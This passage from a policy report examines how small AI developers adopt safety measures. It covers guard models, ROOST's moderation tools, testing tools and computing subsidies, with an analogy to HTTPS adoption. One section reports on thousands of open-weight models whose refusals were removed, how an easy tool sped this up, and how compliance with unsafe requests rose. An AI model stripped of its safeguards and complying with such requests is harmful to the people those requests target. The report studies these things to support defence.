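All three studies cover developers chosen for their popularity or the power of their models. The index covers only companies at or near the front of the field. Nine of the ten developers in the table from Casper and colleagues are companies, most of them large. The tenth, GSAI-ML, is a university group whose report mentions none of the five safeguards, but one group isn't enough to generalize from. Chae and colleagues don't compare large developers with small ones.

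The wider market is less dominated by companies than these samples suggest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found that companies accounted for 37 per cent of downloads of the most popular models in 2025, down from 69 per cent in 2022 and earlier. Individual users accounted for 38.7 per cent, online communities for 9.6 per cent, universities for 9.2 per cent and non-profits for 5.4 per cent. *The ATOM Report* (2026), however, lists Meta, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft as the leading open-model organisations.

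Many of the individuals counted in these figures adapt a company's model or repackage it to run on cheaper hardware, so the figures don't show that individuals train most of the popular models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that specialise in repackaging accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. A repackaged model still reflects the company's choices about pretraining data, but its model card may omit the original's warnings. Safety researchers have mostly ignored the people who do this work.

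Many small developers never appear on Hugging Face. A startup that puts a good filter in front of a hosted model releases no weights, so a study of released models will miss it. Small developers also don't necessarily do less just because large ones do little. A small company with one demanding client, such as a school, may have a stronger reason to use a filter than a large company that gives its model away.

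The studies show that a small developer that picks a popular base model will usually get one with no documented protection against tampering, and often with little information about what its makers filtered out. It is also becoming harder for developers to check the training data themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and earlier, but 39.8 per cent in 2025.

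### Variants with the safeguards removed

A developer's safeguards may not last after release, because some people deliberately remove them and share the modified models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company found 12,360 repositories, or project pages, linked to removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies. The rest held merged models and datasets.

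Other researchers have found thousands of such models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on the site. Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). In a November 2025 talk, Casper said a simple search turned up about 7,000 models.

These numbers can't show a trend, because the researchers used different search methods and definitions. Some counted every copy of a modified model, and a single model can have many. 10a Labs also used a language model to classify the repositories without having people check its answers, and didn't measure how many relevant repositories it missed. The counts agree only on the rough scale, which is thousands of models. By Lin and colleagues' figures, these make up under 2 per cent of the language models on the site.

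Removing the safeguards makes a model much more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on requests for help with activities such as crime and election disinformation. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2 per cent of the unsafe requests, while the modified ones complied with 74.1 per cent. Some people download modified models because they dislike unnecessary refusals, not because they intend harm. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, 10a Labs classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

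Original developers can do little about these variants once they have spread. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original modified model an average of 2.4 times, so copies remain available after a website removes the first one. Trained refusals are the most familiar safeguard in released models, and people routinely remove them. The modifications 10a Labs studied target these refusals, not the gaps in knowledge left by a pretraining filter.

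The spread of these variants is also some evidence of how published methods reach people with few resources. Research on removing safeguards had been public since at least 2024, but using it took some expertise. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the process has recently become much more accessible and popular. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month before an easy-to-use tool appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people and groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

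The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the increase, because people made about 150 a month in other ways, which is also well above the earlier rate. Still, the pattern fits Cohen and Levinthal's prediction that an innovation spreads faster when it requires less expertise from its users. Safety methods may not spread as quickly even with equally easy tools, because developers have to pay for the filters they add and may get complaints, whereas removing a model's refusals immediately gives people a model that does more of what they ask.

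## Shared safety tools

The number of models with their refusals removed rose sharply after somebody released an easy tool for removing refusals. Several organisations hope safeguards will spread in a similar way if developers get maintained software instead of papers, with default settings, updates and someone to ask for help.

Much of the work behind such software has little to do with research, but a small team could easily give up without it. Coop, ROOST's free program for reviewing flagged content, at first needed about 20 gigabytes of memory. By version 1.0, in June 2026, ROOST had cut this to about 8. In Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, an interview about the release, Alex Garnett of the social network Bluesky said that a server of that size costs about $10 a month. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, staff also rewrote the documentation and added a settings page,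 so companies no longer have to edit the database directly to let users appeal against decisions.

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. François and colleagues, who reported its conclusions, think that a lack of standards makes safety methods slower and therefore more expensive to deploy. Many tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, so a startup has to write the connecting code itself. Datasets also lack standards, so if two teams define hate speech differently, a startup must relabel their examples before combining them. Most of the available training methods against jailbreaks and prompt injection were research artefacts rather than finished tools.

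This diagnosis fits the high fixed costs that small developers face, but François and colleagues give no figures for the extra time or money. Some of them also had a stake in the remedy. Columbia and Mozilla later launched ROOST with Camille François as founding president, and her co-author Juliet Shen is now its head of product.

### A guard model that reads the developer's rules

Most guard models learn a fixed definition of unsafe content from thousands of labelled examples, so a developer who wants different rules has to retrain them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, takes a written policy along with each piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives a label. The developer can read the reasoning. A games forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and could quickly change the definition of cheating by editing the policy.

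OpenAI developed this approach for its own products. It rewarded an internal model, Safety Reasoner, for reaching the same judgements as human experts under a given policy. The open models use a version of the same approach.

In its main test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3 per cent and GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 43.2 per cent. This scoring rule can produce low scores even when a model judges most individual policies correctly. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 46 per cent of the time. The score also doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms.

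gpt-oss-safeguard's lead over GPT-5 also depends on the test. GPT-5 did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of users' questions to an open-source chatbot. These questions are probably closer to what a tutor receives. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

It is also slow. ROOST notes that guard models of this kind can write hundreds of tokens of reasoning for each decision. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16 per cent of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To reduce this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out content on subjects such as biology or self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Sometimes it sends the user an answer before checking it, so the user doesn't have to wait.

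A small developer would struggle to copy the first of these arrangements. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard to developers who lack the examples to train a classifier, but also suggests putting a trained classifier in front of it. A startup could use someone else's classifier or a list of keywords, but anything that filter misses would never reach gpt-oss-safeguard.

The larger version, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to OpenAI's Hugging Face page for the model. Running one chip all month would cost about $1,800 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The smaller version can run on cheaper hardware.

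### From writing a policy to reviewing appeals

Suppose the three people with the homework tutor decide to use the guard model, with Coop to manage the cases that need a person. The work would divide roughly like this:

| Step | What the tools do | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Write a policy | Provide a template and six policies for teenagers | Decide what their pupils may ask and adapt the wording |
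| Connect the model | Return a label for each message | Write the code that sends messages and acts on labels |
| Choose a threshold | Give a reason or confidence level on request | Decide how many false alarms to accept |
| Handle errors | Show the reasoning and accept a new policy without retraining | Label examples, find the cause, rewrite the policy and test it again |
| Review appeals | Queue the cases and record decisions | Read each case and decide |

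The first step, writing a policy, is easier than it used to be. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few borderline examples. It also recommends avoiding words such as "generally", stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and sending unclear cases to a person.

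The ready-made teen policies follow this pattern. The dangerous activities policy allows a pupil to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but not where to buy it for a viral challenge that involves taking too much. The policy also covers "unsafe experimentation", which the tutoring company would have to think about because some of its pupils will ask about chemistry practicals.

The company would also have to shorten the policies and find out what the shorter versions miss. OpenAI's early tests suggest that the model works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words. The policy on dangerous activities is about 800 words long. Each policy added to the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy, but running all six separately requires six checks for every message.

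Choosing a threshold is partly a decision about staff time. Suppose pupils send 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 are dangerous. A strict filter that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones would produce 18 correct flags and about 100 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take nearly four hours a day. A looser filter that catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent would produce 34 flags, which would take a little over an hour to review, but it would miss six dangerous messages instead of two. The company could skip the review and block everything the filter flags, but most of the pupils it blocked would have done nothing wrong.

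gpt-oss-safeguard has no simple setting for this choice because it returns a label instead of a numerical score. A developer can make the policy stricter, or ask for a confidence level and send the less certain cases to a person. PolicyLM, a small model that ROOST added to its collection in 2026, also reads a written policy but gives each category a score from 0 to 1, which makes the choice more direct.

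Whichever model they use, the staff need to rerun their labelled test messages every time they change the wording, because a change that fixes one mistake can cause others. They also have to decide whether the tutor should stop answering if the guard model crashes, which would frustrate users, or continue without a filter.

Coop can let users appeal decisions, but appeals add to the review workload. A fair system would give each appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, which is difficult in a company of three people. ROOST plans to add second reviews and test cases with known answers, so that a company can check whether its reviewers are consistent. Production-ready backtesting, which shows what a changed rule would have done to past content, is further down its list.

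### ROOST and the Kyodo case

Matching the safety measures of established social media companies takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars", according to the Bluesky team, quoted in ROOST's launch letter. ROOST started with $28 million, and its founders include Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, its partners agreed to use ROOST's tools and contribute code back.

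ROOST's two main tools are Osprey and Coop. Osprey, which the chat company Discord built and donated, applies human-written rules to a stream of events. A rule might flag a new account that sends the same link to 50 strangers. Coop, whose code ROOST bought from a startup called Cove, handles the cases that need human judgement, and can also report child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse for such reports. The two tools don't yet exchange information, though ROOST is working on it. Developers can connect gpt-oss-safeguard to Osprey and run the model only on ambiguous cases, which avoids much of the computation.

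These tools were built mainly for platforms where people post or send messages. An AI company could use them to review its users' prompts and its model's outputs, but most evidence on how they perform comes from social platforms.

Kyodo, a messaging platform that has carried over 150 million messages, is the best example of a small team using Coop. Shen told Off Protocol that Kyodo runs Coop for less than $200 a month. Kyodo's chief executive says the tool transformed how the company protects people, especially children, and calls ROOST's support "impeccable". ROOST says Coop caught threats that had previously gone undetected.

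This is good evidence that a small team can deploy a shared tool and keep it running cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the tool reduced harm. ROOST published the praise in its own announcement, which gave no false alarm rate and no count of threats before and after the tool was deployed. The $200 presumably covers servers, not the people who review cases. Kyodo also had help from ROOST's staff, who could give a few early users much more attention than a thousand.

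Even with that help, a small team still has to write its own connection to send its platform's content into Coop. Garnett installed version 1.0 and praised the setup and documentation, but found no ready-made connection, and Shen agreed that this was the last missing piece of the deployment guide. A small team may not get around to writing one. Garnett said that new projects building on Bluesky's network often haven't dealt with moderation yet, because a two-person team works on other things first.

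ROOST also reports that an unnamed company with tens of millions of users estimates it cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent after moving to Coop. With that many users, the company probably isn't one of the under-resourced developers that free tools are meant to help, and it evidently had safety tools already. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show that anyone gained a safeguard they would otherwise have lacked.

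### Counting deployments

ROOST lists six production users across its two main tools, *Coop* and *Osprey*. Coop's GitHub page lists three, and a copy of the equivalent page for Osprey lists the other three.

| User | Tool | Connection to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kyodo | Coop | Small messaging platform |
| Notion | Coop | Already used Cove's product before it became Coop |
| Musubi | Coop | Sells a hosted version of Coop |
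| Discord | Osprey | Built Osprey |
| Bluesky | Osprey | Adopted it for its safety investigations |
| Matrix.org | Osprey | Open messaging project |

Only Kyodo, Bluesky and Matrix.org appear to have gained a tool because ROOST made it open. Discord would have had Osprey anyway, and in ROOST's announcement, Notion's head of platform security describes the progress Notion had already made with Cove. Still, opening the code may have kept Notion's tool available after Cove stopped selling it, and Musubi's hosted version could reach companies that don't install the software themselves.

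The lists are probably incomplete, since users have to add their own names and companies may not want to reveal how they catch abuse. They can also be hard to reconcile with other accounts. Off Protocol's show notes describe Bluesky as a user of Coop, but Bluesky isn't on ROOST's list, and Garnett says Bluesky's moderators use a different program called Ozone.

Counting organisations also hides large differences in scale. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that Osprey processes over 45 million events a day at Bluesky and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions, or about one for every 450 events. These figures clearly show that Bluesky has deployed Osprey, but not how many of the enforcement actions were correct.

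Downloads are the easiest figure to find for gpt-oss-safeguard. Hugging Face showed 5,595 downloads of the larger version in one month in the summer of 2026, but this doesn't measure how many developers adopted it. One engineer may download the model five times while setting up a server, and the count also includes people who decided the model was too slow and may include students who tried it once and deleted it. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download the model once and check millions of messages, or use a copy on another company's servers and download nothing.

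### Tools for testing

Testing tools can help a developer find out whether a model needs a safeguard and whether an existing one works. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a free framework for writing and running tests. It handles repetitive steps such as sending tasks to a model, giving it tools and scoring its answers. Nvidia's garak tries known kinds of attack on a model, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, and reports which ones worked. Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers to report flaws in AI systems, offers a scanner and free assessments.

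Shared safety tools save a small developer from having to invent attacks or write test software, but the developer still has to decide which failures matter for its product. François and colleagues found that most safety tests use single questions. A pupil talking to an AI tutor, however, may work up to a dangerous request gradually over an hour. They also found that ordinary users of a model can have trouble running the available benchmarks.

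Usage figures for testing tools need even more careful interpretation than those for guard models, because running a test does not by itself protect anyone. A developer who finds that a third of the attacks worked and releases the model unchanged has used the tool without adopting a safeguard. A better measure would be how many developers fixed something and then retested.

### Who keeps the tools working

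A free tool can become a burden if its maintainers leave. In *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen thanks 19 contributors to the July 2026 release, ten of them new. At least two of the nine returning contributors work for ROOST. New volunteers are a good sign, but they can stop at any time, and fewer may want to do tedious work such as security fixes than to build new features. ROOST reduces this risk by paying staff, though according to its plans, some advanced features depend on continued resources and a larger team.

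The non-profit ROOST gets its money and some of its technology from large companies. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST calls OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn". The licence lets people keep using the released weights, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep the model up to date. The announcement also includes praise for the model from ROOST's chief technology officer. ROOST had worked on the release and OpenAI had helped to found ROOST, so an independent comparison would be more useful to a developer choosing between guard models.

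Corporate users can also shape a tool's design to suit their own needs. IFTAS's *Social Web Trust Safety Needs Assessment Report 2025* (2026), based on a survey of online community moderators, found that moderation tools increasingly suit large "flagship" communities and work less well for small ones. The survey also found one moderator per 3,500 active accounts, down from one per 1,200, although IFTAS warns that a different mix of communities could explain the drop. The survey covers social networks, not AI developers, and doesn't single out ROOST.

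ROOST has responded to some needs of small users, for example by cutting Coop's memory use after Garnett complained. Osprey is harder to use. Its rules are written in a specialised language that Shen admits takes time to learn, and until the July release investigators had to read the source code to see which rules were active. ROOST is working on a way to ask questions in plain language, which could help small teams more than another detection feature would.

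### Languages and false reassurance

Small developers outside the English-speaking world get less from these tools. François and colleagues found that content filters focus mainly on English text in chatbots. ROOST says that many safety tools assume a North American user and offer limited support for other languages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) includes tests in several languages, but they only evaluate the model as a chatbot, which isn't its intended use. They don't directly measure how well it applies a policy to a message in Hindi or Swahili.

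OpenAI invites developers to translate the teen policies. Translation may be enough where the model already understands the language well, but a developer would need labelled examples in that language to check. Policies also need local knowledge, since one that names American challenges and medicines won't cover whatever is spreading among teenagers in Jakarta. Volunteers can fill some gaps, as Mashbean Huang did by writing a guide to Coop in Traditional Chinese, but a guide doesn't improve detection.

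Developers may also trust a tool more than they should. OpenAI calls its teen policies a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and says they don't include everything in its internal policies. A hurried startup could still install them, tell parents that it uses OpenAI's safety rules and never check what gets through. If parents or teachers then supervised pupils less, the pupils might be worse off than with no filter. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

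There is evidence that people publish and recommend unreliable tools. François and colleagues cite research by the World Privacy Forum, which found that many AI tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, used faulty or discredited ways of measuring properties such as fairness. Accuracy can be uncertain even for established kinds of detection. ROOST released Coop 1.0 as a complete system for handling child sexual abuse material in June 2026, and in November it launched a study of the accuracy of tools for detecting such material. The study should help, but companies already rely on those tools.

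A good guide to existing tools might prevent some of these mistakes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a free online hub for AI security tools and advice. Each entry would state what a tool is and isn't good for and when someone last reviewed it. Curators would mark outdated tools. Software developers who aren't security experts would get a short "Start here" section with basic checks and common failures.

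Gekker and colleagues used interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts to rank possible improvements to AI security. The hub came first for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance. Both rankings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured what such a hub would achieve. Some of the team work for companies that could profit from the paper's other recommendations, but they don't list the hub among those that would help their businesses.

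The proposal is modest enough to be practical, since one person or a small team could start it and thorough testing of tools would wait until there is money for it. Without that testing, an entry could offer limited reassurance, because a recent review date shows only that somebody looked at the tool. ROOST already keeps a directory of open safety tools, so a new hub would be most useful if it added frank notes about quality rather than another list. A warning that nobody has tested a filter in Hindi would take a minute to write. Without it, a three-person company in Delhi might learn this only after a pupil got hurt.

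## Free and subsidised access to computing power, models and testing

A good directory could help a small company find a filter that works in Hindi, but the company would still need money for the chips to run the filter and the people to test it. Governments and AI companies sometimes cover part of that cost. Their help may be general, such as cheap computing time that a developer can use for anything, or tied to safety work, such as a free test or credits for running evaluations.

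The difference matters because a developer can use the same chips to make a model safer or to make it perform better. If the three people with the homework tutor received $10,000 of free computing, they could test their filter on thousands of pupils' questions or train the tutor to explain algebra more clearly, which would probably bring in more customers than testing the filter would.

Tying the help to safety only partly solves this. Suppose the company had already set aside $3,000 for testing, and a funder gives it $3,000 in testing credits. It can use the credits for the tests it had planned and spend its own $3,000 on algebra, so it does no more testing than before. If it had planned no tests, the same credits would pay for $3,000 of new testing. Tied help therefore leads to the most additional safety work among developers who would otherwise do little, though they may also be the least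 likely to apply.

### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how general subsidies affect developers who are racing one another. Each developer buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. The results are a level of performance, p, and a level of safety, s:

p = b · X_p^β

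s = a · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here a and b are constants, and α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The most important number is θ, which sets how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. Performance has no effect on safety if θ is zero, but each gain in performance undoes a lot of safety work if θ is high.

Only one developer wins the race. Its chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The chance that a developer doesn't cause a disaster is s/(1 + s). In the main version of the model any developer can cause one, so the chance that nobody does, σ, is the product of these figures. Each developer then tries to maximise

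σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

The prize is worth 1, d is what the developer loses in a disaster, and the last term is its computing bill.

Each developer's best choice depends on what the others choose, and Jensen and colleagues couldn't find a formula for the outcome. They wrote a program that starts with a guess at everyone's spending and repeatedly calculates each developer's best response to its rivals' previous choices. When the choices stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing its own spending alone. The team's conclusions are patterns in the model's behaviour, checked on a finite set of parameter values but not mathematically proven.

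When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. To see why, suppose the price falls far enough that every developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. Safety, s, then changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1:

| θ | Change in s after doubling | A developer that had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster |
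|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 19% | 91.5% |
| 1 | None | 90% |
| 2 | Falls 29% | 86.4% |

The developers put twice as much computing into safety in all three cases, but in the last one the added difficulty of making their systems safe outweighs the extra safety work. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for real systems. They think a significant trade-off is probably more likely, but also cite a study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly with size.

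The results change when a funder can offer each developer a different price. With a large enough subsidy to one developer, the funder can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants, because the rivals can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy to the same developer can make a disaster more likely. The benefit of the large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, even a developer far ahead of its rivals would have a reason to keep spending on performance.

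Helping the weaker developer often turns out badly too. When θ is high, a moderate subsidy does more for safety if it goes to the developer that is better at turning computing into performance. Giving it to the weaker one narrows the gap between the two, and they cut corners on safety to stay ahead. In one set of runs where the subsidised developer paid half price, the best policy at the highest values of θ was to subsidise neither. Helping the weaker developer is better only when θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster.

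Subsidising a safety-conscious developer does not always avoid these problems. In the model, a safety-conscious developer is one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising it is better than subsidising its rival if the rival believes safety is almost trivially easy, but this result holds only in a version of the model where only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the more careful developer often reduces safety.

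Jensen and colleagues also tried defining concern for safety as how much a developer expects to lose in a disaster. Under many settings, it was better to subsidise the less concerned developer. The subsidy gives that developer a lead, so it feels less pressure to cut corners, and its more careful rival won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. If the careful developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival cuts corners, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for it.

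For a funder, this means that cheap computing isn't a safety programme in itself, and that being slightly more careful than competitors is a weak reason for a developer to receive it. But the conclusion applies best to small laboratories racing to build powerful AI systems. In the theoretical model, developers compete for a single prize, and a disaster harms everyone. They know one another's abilities and beliefs, can't leave the race, buy only computing, and value safety only because a disaster would harm them.

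The homework tutor's situation differs in nearly all of these respects. Many tutoring companies can succeed at once, and a bad answer mostly harms the pupil who receives it. A general subsidy to such a company is therefore less likely to set off a dangerous race, but it may not do much for safety either. In the hypothetical example of the startup and its classifier, free computing barely reduced the bill.

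### Help that depends on safe behaviour

General help can still encourage safety if developers have to earn it. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied a race in which careless developers move faster than careful ones but may lose everything in a disaster. If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, everybody would do better if all developers were careful, but careless ones tend to win and others copy them.

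The team then added developers who sacrifice some of their own speed to speed up any rival that behaved safely in the previous round, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If this adds 3 to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers who reward safety can compete with careless ones once the risk passes about 44 per cent, instead of 78. Slowing down careless rivals reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well in most cases. But when the risk was low, slowing rivals down could also suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone, while rewards did not.

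In this model the rewards come from competitors, and those who give them stay rare because competitors do better by accepting help without giving any. A public funder wouldn't face that problem, but it would have to check whether applicants had behaved safely. That is much harder in reality than in the model, where everyone can see what happened in the previous round.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* suggests that governments could check by requiring anyone who receives public money for AI to open their systems to auditors. It describes a proposed scale of assurance that runs from limited outside testing, where most private audits are today, to checks strict enough to support an international treaty. Even a basic audit would mean extra work for a three-person company, so a funder that required one would probably have to pay for that work too.

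*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents another economic model, in which subsidies lower the price of safety work itself. One company provides an AI model, and several competing firms build products on it. All of them can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents such as bad legal advice less common. Accidents cost the firms money but don't directly cost the provider anything, so the provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

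With some letters changed, the total level of safety training that each firm wants is

K = (ghA/λ)^(1/(1 + g))

where λ is the price of safety training, h is how strongly the firm's accident costs respond to it, A is how strongly the firm's profits depend on its costs, and g is how quickly accidents become rarer with more training. If g is 1, a subsidy that halves the price raises K by 41 per cent.

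Each firm counts the provider's work towards K and pays only for the rest. If firms are buying some safety training themselves, a subsidy to the provider will therefore mostly replace their spending, so subsidising the firms is better. If the provider's work already exceeds K, the firms buy nothing more, and only a subsidy to the provider raises the total. Tsoy adds that firms might collectively be willing to pay the provider for more safety, but that they don't end up doing so when each negotiates its fee separately. A subsidy could partly fill the gap.

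The formula also implies that a discount won't affect developers who lose nothing from accidents, because h is then zero and so is K, whatever the price. For example, a startup whose customers never find out about its failures would buy no safety training even at half price.

Two of Tsoy's other assumptions make subsidies look more effective than they would be for small developers. The first is that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, although it badly damaged the reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested. The second is that the cost of safety work rises in proportion to its amount, with no fixed startup cost. Tsoy's model also covers only everyday failures, not catastrophic ones, and its competing firms are all identical.

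### Who can use the existing programmes

Real programmes differ in whom they admit and in whether the help is tied to safety:

| Programme | Help | Main recipients | Tied to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since January 2024 | Computing, data and models | Researchers and educators; small firms mainly if they hold a federal grant | Not generally |
| CalCompute, planned under a 2025 California law | A public computing cluster | For the plan, due by January 2027, to settle | Partly, by its stated aims |
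| EU AI Factories | Time on public supercomputers, with support | Startups and small companies as well as researchers | No |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, 2025 | Pairing with specialist testers | 17 organisations with AI applications | Yes |
| Anthropic's researcher programme | $1,000 of model use, sometimes more | Safety researchers | Yes |
| OpenAI's researcher programme | Up to $1,000 of model use | Safety researchers | Yes |

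Few of these schemes are both open to a tutoring startup and meant for safety. In Europe, the startup could apply for supercomputer time, but it would not have to use that time on its filter. The Singapore pilot came closest to what the startup needs, because its testers looked at working applications and not just the underlying models. But the pilot paired 17 organisations with testers one by one, and it would need far more testers to serve thousands of startups.

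According to *If open source is to win, it must go public*, grants of computing time on Europe's public supercomputers helped groups train open models for languages such as Finnish, Swedish and Italian. But the grants spread the supply so thinly that no single project had enough to build a leading model. A newer project, OpenEuroLLM, brings together 20 institutions and has over 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers.

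An allocation of 10 million chip-hours would easily cover some safety methods that need a lot of computing power. The *Deep Ignorance* filter needed roughly 2,900 chip-hours, or 0.03 per cent of that allocation. Filtering a larger body of text would take more, but probably still only a small share of the total. Whether a project filters its data would then depend on its priorities and staff rather than its computing budget.

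Grants also end, while safety work has to continue. A one-year grant can pay for a test of this year's model and leave nobody to test the next one. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that attacking a model to find its weaknesses, training it to behave well and watching for new harms all need sustained investment, which volunteers and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide. The problem is real, although several of the paper's authors work for organisations that promote public AI and so have an interest in proposing it as the remedy.

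Other public projects let developers use models without owning the hardware to run them. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, uses donated computing to offer free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The US-based National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers run open-weight models remotely and examine or alter their internal computations. A university group could use it to develop a probe like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but a company would still need somewhere to run the probe for its customers.

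Counting grants or chip-hours can't show whether free or subsidised access changed safety practice. *If open source is to win, it must go public* lists models, chip-hours and downloads as the results of public computing, but not safeguards. A programme with more good applicants than places could learn more by choosing among them at random, then comparing the safeguards used by accepted and rejected applicants a year later.

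### What a thousand dollars of credit buys

Company credits are small and meant for people who study AI safety. In a mid-2025 list, the Future of Life Institute describes the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes in the table and finds no equivalent mentoring or funding at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Google DeepMind provided mentors for a training programme in safety research. The list gives the size of the credits but not the number of recipients or what they found.

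$1,000 is enough to run a simple test many times. At the prices Irregular reported, it would pay for about 260 attempts at the cryptography challenge, enough for a 99 per cent chance of seeing the model succeed at least once. But it would pay for only 24 attempts at the network challenge, which would give about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. It might not cover even half of one pass through GAIA with a leading model.

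The credits also come with the companies' standard usage policies, which may bar researchers from sending the most dangerous prompts. *If open source is to win, it must go public* notes that outside auditors may be monitored, that a company can withdraw their access, and that they often can't verify which version of a model they are testing. Deeper access is rare. The Future of Life Institute cites one example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to whom Anthropic gave the same access as an employee.

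Larger grants have also gone to research. OpenAI offered $10 million in 2023 for work on aligning superhuman AI, and in 2024 Anthropic invited outside groups to apply for money to develop tests of advanced capabilities. Neither programme pays startups to put safeguards into their products, though small developers might eventually benefit from the tests, since Anthropic wanted the groups to be able to share them with governments, researchers and other companies.

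DeepSeek and Z.ai offered no credits but had released the weights of their leading models, which lets researchers examine the models without permission. This gives researchers more freedom than $1,000 of access to a closed model, but they have to find their own hardware.

### How website encryption spread

Website encryption is a much better-measured case of small organisations adopting a public security method after it became free and easy to use. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, stops anyone between a reader and a website from reading or altering the page. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but in 2015 browsers still loaded 55 to 70 per cent of pages without it, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019).

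To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to its encryption key. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. The owner also had to choose a product, prove control of the site, install the certificate using obscure commands and repeat the work when it expired. Installation alone often took over an hour. A 2013 study found that only 45 per cent of certificates were correctly configured.

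The non-profit Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, made website certificates free and automated most of the work of getting and installing them. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the site by publishing a random code there, and installs the result. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewal. The organisation spent about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or roughly two cents for each website name it covered in January 2019.

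A lower price might not have been enough. Another company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged customers to cancel them, which caused trouble in 2014 when a serious software flaw forced many sites to replace theirs. Aas and colleagues argue that offering certificates for free and issuing them automatically depend on each other. A hosting company can't switch on encryption for a million customers if it has to arrange a payment for each one. A non-profit also needs automation to give away millions of certificates, because its employees couldn't check each one.

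Researchers measured what followed in several ways:

| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded over HTTPS | Reports from Chrome browsers | From 30–45% in 2015 to 72–95% in 2019 |
| Long-popular websites without encryption | Repeated scans of 141,000 sites | From 44% in September 2015 to 14% in January 2019 |
| Names still renewing after a year | Public logs of all Let's Encrypt certificates | Over 70% |
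| Names actually using their certificate | Scan of 25,000 names, November 2016 | At least 63% |

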